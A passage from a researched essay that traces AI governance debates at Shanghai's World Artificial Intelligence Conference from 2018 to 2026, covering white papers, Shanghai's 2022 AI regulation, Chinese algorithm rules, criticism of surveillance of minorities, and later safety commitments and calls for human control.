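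Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, told the opening session that more was still unknown than known about AI, and that the whole world had to make it controllable and reliable. This uncertainty could be as good a reason to delay selling AI products as to delay writing laws.

### "AI Governance in 2019"

Ten weeks before WAIC 2020, the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science published a more international collection of views, *AI Governance in 2019: A Year in Review*. According to Lanteigne's *Research summary* (2020), it contained 44 short articles by 50 experts, 20 of whom were women. Lanteigne praised the cooperation between Chinese and foreign authors but criticised the editors for including no Black experts.

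Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleague Caroline Jeanmaire wrote about "provably beneficial" AI. Russell worries that developers usually give a machine a fixed goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, a very capable machine may do great damage pursuing it. He would prefer machines that aim to satisfy human wishes but remain uncertain what those wishes are. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, because their objection is evidence that it may be making a mistake. "Provably" means that its designers could prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that people would be better off with it.

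Several authors wrote about GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI had released in stages in 2019, smallest version first, because of fears of misuse. Four members of OpenAI contributed an article on when AI researchers should publish their work. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, argued for a partnership between China and the United States.

The collection does not appear to have been a WAIC document. The institute was not one of the conference's hosts, and neither Lanteigne nor Shine's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI* linked the collection to the conference. But the collection shows that a Shanghai institution was publishing work on controlling highly capable AI in 2020, a few months before the city's main AI event focused on biased classifiers and altered road signs.

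### The documents of 2021

Visitors returned in July 2021, and Li Qiang opened the conference by calling for a better balance between development and *anquan*. He also said he wanted Shanghai to become the world's best testing ground for AI, according to Kankan News (2021). The main governance forum that day produced a plan for the testing. Shanghai Daily's *Plan for AI pilot zone for Shanghai released* (2021) describes field experiments on AI in the city and a system to detect and evaluate risks. China Daily's *Shanghai unveils 10-year AI plan* (2021) also lists technical standards and early warnings, and names medical diagnosis and help for the elderly among the first uses.

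Standards and evaluation were both among the previous year's nine recommendations, so the plan seems to continue that work. The public record contains little about who organised the forum or what its speakers said.

The organisers listed three more documents among the conference's results in their own report: a new edition of the legal blue book, an agreement on open data and a white paper on trustworthy AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, wrote the white paper with the research academy of the online retailer JD. The organisers' list is good evidence that the white paper came out at WAIC. He (2021), in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*, also wrote that CAICT released it "during the event", and the file name of the Chinese text contains the date 9 July, the second day. The session at which CAICT released it is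 less clear.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) focuses mainly on whether AI is stable, explainable and fair. It recommends wider use of federated learning and differential privacy to protect systems against attack. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's record was used. The paper also calls for more legislation and commercial insurance for AI, as the lawyers had in 2019.

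The paper's last proposal was for caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the "strong" AI of the 2018 discussions. This went a little further than the national principles, which had called only for research into the risks of advanced AI. The proposal was not binding, and it made up a small part of the paper, which was about the ordinary reliability of products. Tao Dacheng, who directed JD's academy, said the first task was to find ways to measure stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness.

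Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who headed the national committee behind the eight principles, also spoke at WAIC 2021. He said China had first reacted to problems as they arose, then begun to address them proactively and comprehensively. He now recommended "agile governance", in which officials write rules while engineers develop the technology. This is close to Megvii's "govern while developing", but involves the state from the beginning.

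On 25 September 2021, Xue's committee issued its next important document at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The document set out ethical norms for AI, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). In an interview with Tsinghua University, Xue said that the forum was China's best-known on scientific innovation and would bring the norms the most publicity. Evidently WAIC was not yet the automatic place to announce national policy on AI ethics.

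### The forum of 2022

The record for 2022, the year of Shanghai's lockdown, is even thinner. The best-documented governance session is the Intelligent Society Forum of 2 September, which Tongji University and the Yangpu District government held online and in person. According to Tongji University's *2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference · Intelligent Society Forum Successfully Held* (2022), a deputy dean of its management school presented a plan for an experimental base in Yangpu, which was to become a national model of "intelligent social governance".

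"Governance" here mostly meant using AI to run a city, much as it had in Xi's letter four years earlier. The speakers presented research from their disciplines and made suggestions for the Yangpu experiment. Tongji's short account mentions no new principles for developers, although Shanghai passed its own AI law later that month.

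## What came of the early statements, and what did they leave out?

The standing committee of Shanghai's legislature passed a law on AI on 22 September 2022, nineteen days after that year's WAIC closed, and it took effect on 1 October. The law is the best available test of whether the forums' advice reached local legislation, because the Commission of Economy and Informatization, which ran WAIC, is also in charge of carrying out the law.

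Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is mostly a plan for building an industry. Only seven of its 72 articles are in the chapter on governance and security. Many of the others offer companies computing power, data, land, loans and help with hiring. Yan Rui, the standing committee's director of legal affairs, said the law's aim was to promote the industry, according to Wang's *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (2022).

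### What the regulation requires

Article 66 creates an expert committee on AI ethics. Its members write guidelines, advise city departments, encourage companies to set up their own ethics systems, and assess risks in areas such as health and public safety. The article gives them no power to stop a product or fine a company.

Under Article 65, the city puts high-risk products on a list and reviews whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For other products, companies disclose information in advance and officials step in if something goes wrong. This could be serious supervision, but the legislators did not define "high-risk" and left the city government to write the procedures later.

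The same article lets city departments draw up a list of minor offences that they will not punish, criticising or advising the offender instead. Wang reported that Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, defended this by saying that scientists learn by making mistakes. But the article covers minor offences committed in the development of the AI industry and mentions production and business operations, not research, so a company that had finished its research years ago could benefit too.

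Article 67 has the firmest language. It bars companies from offering AI products that endanger state security, invade privacy or discriminate against users, and from using algorithms to cheat customers on price. Article 69 forbids employers to set discriminatory conditions when they use AI to hire, promote or discipline staff.

### Similar wording and actual influence

Several of the forums' proposals have a counterpart in the regulation.

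| Proposal at WAIC | Counterpart in the 2022 regulation |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of self-improvement and self-replication (Shanghai Initiative, 2018) | None |
| Divide damages according to fault (2019 Guidelines) | None |
| Insure against unforeseeable accidents (2019 Guidelines) | Article 36 encourages insurers to offer AI policies, but nobody has to buy one |
| Make patents faster (2019 Guidelines) | Article 35 supports rapid review of AI patents |
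| Standards, evaluation and self-regulation (2020 recommendations) | Articles 8, 16 and 37 promote all three, mostly on a voluntary basis |
| A system of supervision (2020 recommendations) | Articles 64 and 65 provide for security inspections and the high-risk list |
| A "safe harbour" for testing AI (Tencent, 2020) | Article 65 promises to explore a regulatory "sandbox", where companies test products under relaxed rules |

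The legislators adopted many of the proposals that would help companies but few that would cost them money. There was still no special rule on who should pay when a robot injured a worker. Experts in 2018 had wanted oversight of machines that improve themselves, but Article 41 supports companies in developing "machine self-learning systems". The phrase probably means ordinary machine learning, but the legislators did not distinguish that from machines that improve themselves.

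The matches are weak evidence that the drafters copied from a forum text, because they could have found the same ideas elsewhere. CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), an American translation, has "people-centered" and "agile governance" in Article 4. Agile governance was one of the eight national principles of 2019, so both the regulation and the speakers at WAIC could have taken it from there. The commission's five-year plan for the AI industry, dated December 2021, already included the ambitions to build a "Shanghai highland" of AI and a world-class industrial cluster. The ban on price discrimination recalls a fear raised at the 2018 forum, that internet companies would overcharge loyal customers, but a national rule against the practice had come into force six months before the regulation passed. In April 2021, the European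 Commission had already proposed sorting AI products by risk.

The legislature of Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China, passed a similar regulation on 30 August 2022, two days before WAIC opened. It too combined promotion of the industry with ethical rules against discrimination and invasion of privacy, according to CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022). Evidently, a city did not need to host WAIC to pass such a law.

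The 2022 forums came too late to supply the draft's main ideas. MLex (2022), a news service on regulation, reported on the second day of the conference that the draft was open for comment until 13 September. The draft already contained the sandbox and the ethics committee.

WAIC appears in the law once, in Article 11, which lists it with the city's import fair as an event through which Shanghai should provide a platform for international cooperation on developing and governing AI. The article does not attribute any ideas to WAIC. A drafting note that cited a forum's text would be much better evidence that the conference influenced the law. So would an unusual proposal that appeared first at WAIC and then in the law, but the most unusual one, on self-replication, was not included.

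Commission officials could still plausibly have picked up ideas at WAIC without recording where they heard them. They organised the conference, received advice from the city's expert committees and then took charge of AI under the regulation. Tencent's proposal for protected trials is the idea they are most likely to have picked up this way, though financial regulators in several countries were already running such trials, known as sandboxes.

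### The binding national rules

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, issued the country's first detailed, binding rules on algorithms. In August 2021 it published a draft on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video app. The final version took effect on 1 March 2022. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off, and to get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affected their interests. Companies had to register algorithms that could sway public opinion. They also had to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by software.

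Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024) that these rules began with the Communist Party's worry about Toutiao, a news app. Its algorithm chose stories for each reader, which weakened the party's control over the news. The protection for workers followed a 2020 magazine article about the dangers that delivery drivers faced from the algorithms that set their routes and times. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added provisions on scheduling.

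A second set of rules covered AI-generated text, pictures and sound. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, credits Tencent with popularising "deep synthesis", a neutral alternative to "deepfakes" that regulators adopted. Companies and experts could therefore shape at least the wording and scope of binding rules in China. But in these cases they did so through the press, research and lobbying, and a conference statement played no visible part.

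The internet regulator was one of WAIC's original hosts, so its officials may well have heard the discussions there. The general demands for fairness and explanation made at the forums resemble parts of the algorithm rules. But the same demands were common in Europe and America, and Sheehan found that Chinese academics, journalists and companies followed foreign debates closely.

The white paper on trustworthy AI from WAIC 2021 is easier to link to practical results. Sheehan (2022), in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, was struck by how quickly CAICT, the state think tank that co-wrote the white paper, moved from principles to tests. By November 2021, CAICT was working with a government-sponsored industry alliance and had issued its first trustworthiness certificates, for facial-recognition systems. Sheehan added that certification might improve the technology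 or might just become a way for officials to extract fees and favours. CAICT did this work with its own staff and partners, so WAIC seems to have been where it presented the paper rather than the reason for the tests.

### Ethics as publicity

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the German institute MERICS, makes the main criticism of such voluntary principles. The researchers accepted that many Chinese companies meant well, but found that few had turned their principles into procedures. They could not tell whether the declarations changed how companies developed AI or only improved their reputations. They also noted that executives used forums such as WAIC to present themselves as "thought leaders" on governance.

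At WAIC 2020, Megvii's Yin Qi described a governance committee. According to MERICS, one of the international members Megvii had listed said he never joined, and it was unclear whether the committee had changed anything.

The more serious charge is about surveillance. MERICS pointed out that the Chinese state is often a major customer of companies that make ethical pledges, and that police forces buy their facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities. It linked Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk to the development of software for tracking minorities, and reported that iFlytek had supplied speech recognition to help police monitor communications in minority languages. The worst abuses were in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where the authorities were holding at least a million Muslims in camps.

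On 9 October 2019 the United States government put 28 Chinese organisations on its "Entity List", which restricts exports to them. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies:

- Dahua
- Hikvision
- iFlytek
- Megvii
- SenseTime
- Xiamen Meiya Pico
- Yitu
- Yixin

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Exporters needed a licence to send these organisations anything covered by American export rules, and officials would normally refuse one for most items. The standard was "reasonable cause to believe", which is lower than a criminal court requires, and the decision needed only a majority vote of officials from several departments.

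The United States listed the companies after the first two editions of WAIC, so organisers in 2018 and 2019 could not have known which ones would be listed, although they could have asked what the companies sold. By 2020 the listing was public. Megvii's Yin Qi spoke at WAIC nine months after it, a clear case of a sanctioned company taking part in a discussion of AI governance. iFlytek's connection is earlier and less direct. One of its executives attended the January 2019 meeting of city advisers that discussed how to run the next WAIC. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, praised Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, so the listing did not keep the company away in the long run.

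The early texts gave such companies little to worry about on this subject. Participants in 2018 discussed what internet companies might learn about their customers, and the 2019 Guidelines covered theft and misuse of personal data. None of the five issues in the Guidelines concerned police use of AI.

By contrast, Article 60 of the 2022 regulation promotes the planned installation of cameras and sensors across the city, and Article 62 promotes AI in public security. Article 67 bans discrimination by ethnicity, but it protects the "user" of a product. If the police use a camera system that picks out Uighurs, the police are the users, so on a literal reading the ban would not protect the people the system picks out.

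According to MERICS, China's leaders see no contradiction here, because they rank national security and stability above individual privacy and claim that the party alone speaks for the collective interest. A conference host could therefore promote fairness in hiring software and stay silent about policing without feeling inconsistent. As a result, the forums left out policing, the use of AI in China that foreign critics most objected to.

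### The case for voluntary principles

Sheehan argued in 2022 that it would be a mistake to dismiss China's AI governance documents as a "fig leaf", despite the country's record on surveillance, because some of the new measures would change how companies built AI. He was writing about national policy, though, and of the three approaches he compared, he ranked the internet regulator's binding rules as the strongest and the science ministry's ethical guidelines as the lightest. The WAIC statements most resemble the ethical guidelines.

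Principles may also prepare the ground for law. Sheehan describes public debate among scholars and companies as "intellectual grist for the bureaucratic mill", which ministries then turn into rules. Three Chinese researchers made a related argument from engineering. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, wrote that principles have no effect on real systems without tools to enforce them. They surveyed Chinese work on several such tools:

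- Testers alter images slightly to see whether a network makes mistakes.
- Mathematicians try to prove that a network will meet a requirement for every possible input.
- Auditors trace a decision back through the data and the program that produced it.

Most of this was too immature for wide commercial use in 2020. Fairness was a problem even in theory, because researchers had several definitions of it, some of them incompatible. For example, a program may be unable to both approve the same share of applicants from two groups and treat any two similar applicants alike. A law that demanded "fairness" without defining it would let companies pick the definition that suited them. This is a decent argument for research and discussion before regulation, and some of that discussion took place at the WAIC forums.

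The third defence is that forums keep people in touch. Sheehan sees China's interest in foreign ideas as a way for outsiders to influence its rules. Even MERICS wrote that many Chinese scholars sincerely wanted to overcome political tensions, and advised Europeans to engage with China on AI, but very cautiously. WAIC brought Chinese officials and foreign experts onto the same programme, including during the pandemic.

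These replies work fairly well against the claim that voluntary principles are useless, but they do much less to answer the complaint about surveillance. A tested and certified facial-recognition system may make fewer mistakes, but if the police use it to track an ethnic minority, greater accuracy makes things worse for those people.

### How the discussion changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after the fifth WAIC, and general-purpose language models soon became the main subject of AI policy. In 2023 a United Nations agency used WAIC to launch an alliance on AI in manufacturing, which was still close to the old industrial agenda. China made a bigger change in 2024, when it added a high-level meeting on global governance to the conference.

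| Editions | Risks named | Systems discussed | Prominent speakers | What people signed or issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Bias, lost privacy, black boxes, hacking, unemployment; self-replication in one passage | Recognition software, hiring programs, driverless cars | Company heads, city leaders, scientists and lawyers | Non-binding initiatives, guidelines and white papers |
| 2024 | Disinformation, crime, terrorism and hacking; extreme risks at one forum | AI in general | Premier Li Qiang | A declaration |
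| 2025 | Poisoned training data, unreliable models, misuse in high-risk fields | Large general-purpose models | Li Qiang, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Seven voluntary industry commitments |
| 2026 | Loss of human control; a widening gap between countries | "Thinking machines" and algorithms that help make decisions | Xi Jinping | An agreement among 29 countries |

Some later documents were no more explicit about extreme risks. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for human supervision of AI and a leading role for the United Nations, but does not mention self-replication, which the 2018 experts had named. It repeatedly uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide" but does not list who "we" are.

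The safety plenary of July 2025 brought together four Turing Award winners: Hinton and Bengio, who helped to invent deep learning, and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and David Patterson. CAICT and its partners presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) there. Companies that join promise to appoint someone responsible for safety and to have specialists test their models for weaknesses by attacking them before release. The commitment on "frontier" risks deals with people who misuse AI but does not mention a system that escapes control. Stuart Russell raised that risk in an interview during the conference and urged developers to give up the race for superintelligent machines and make sure that people "remain in control", according to Jin's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (2025).

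In 2026 control became part of the official message. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must always stay under human control. On the eve of the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, whereas the early forums had produced only advice. The agreement's stated aims include consultation and shared benefit, and the article mentions no limits on what developers may build.

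Xi's list of problems had changed since his 2018 letter. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) gives the four questions he asked that year, which were about living with thinking machines, security when algorithms take part in decisions, ethics, and the gap between those who have AI and those who do not. Employment, one of the five areas in the letter, was no longer on the list.

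Many of the same people and institutions remained involved. Li Qiang, who read out Xi's letter in 2018 as Shanghai's party secretary, returned as premier at WAIC 2025 and proposed the new international organisation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city unveiled in 2020 as one of its industrial projects, helped present the 2025 safety commitments. CAICT led the work on those commitments four years after its white paper on trustworthy AI. Xue Lan, who recommended agile governance at WAIC 2021, explained Xi's speech on state television in 2026.

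The phrases also lasted. Robin Li called for AI to be "safe and controllable" on the first morning of the 2018 conference, and Xi used almost the same words in 2026. In 2025 the translators of the industry commitments finally used both English words for *anquan*, "security and safety".
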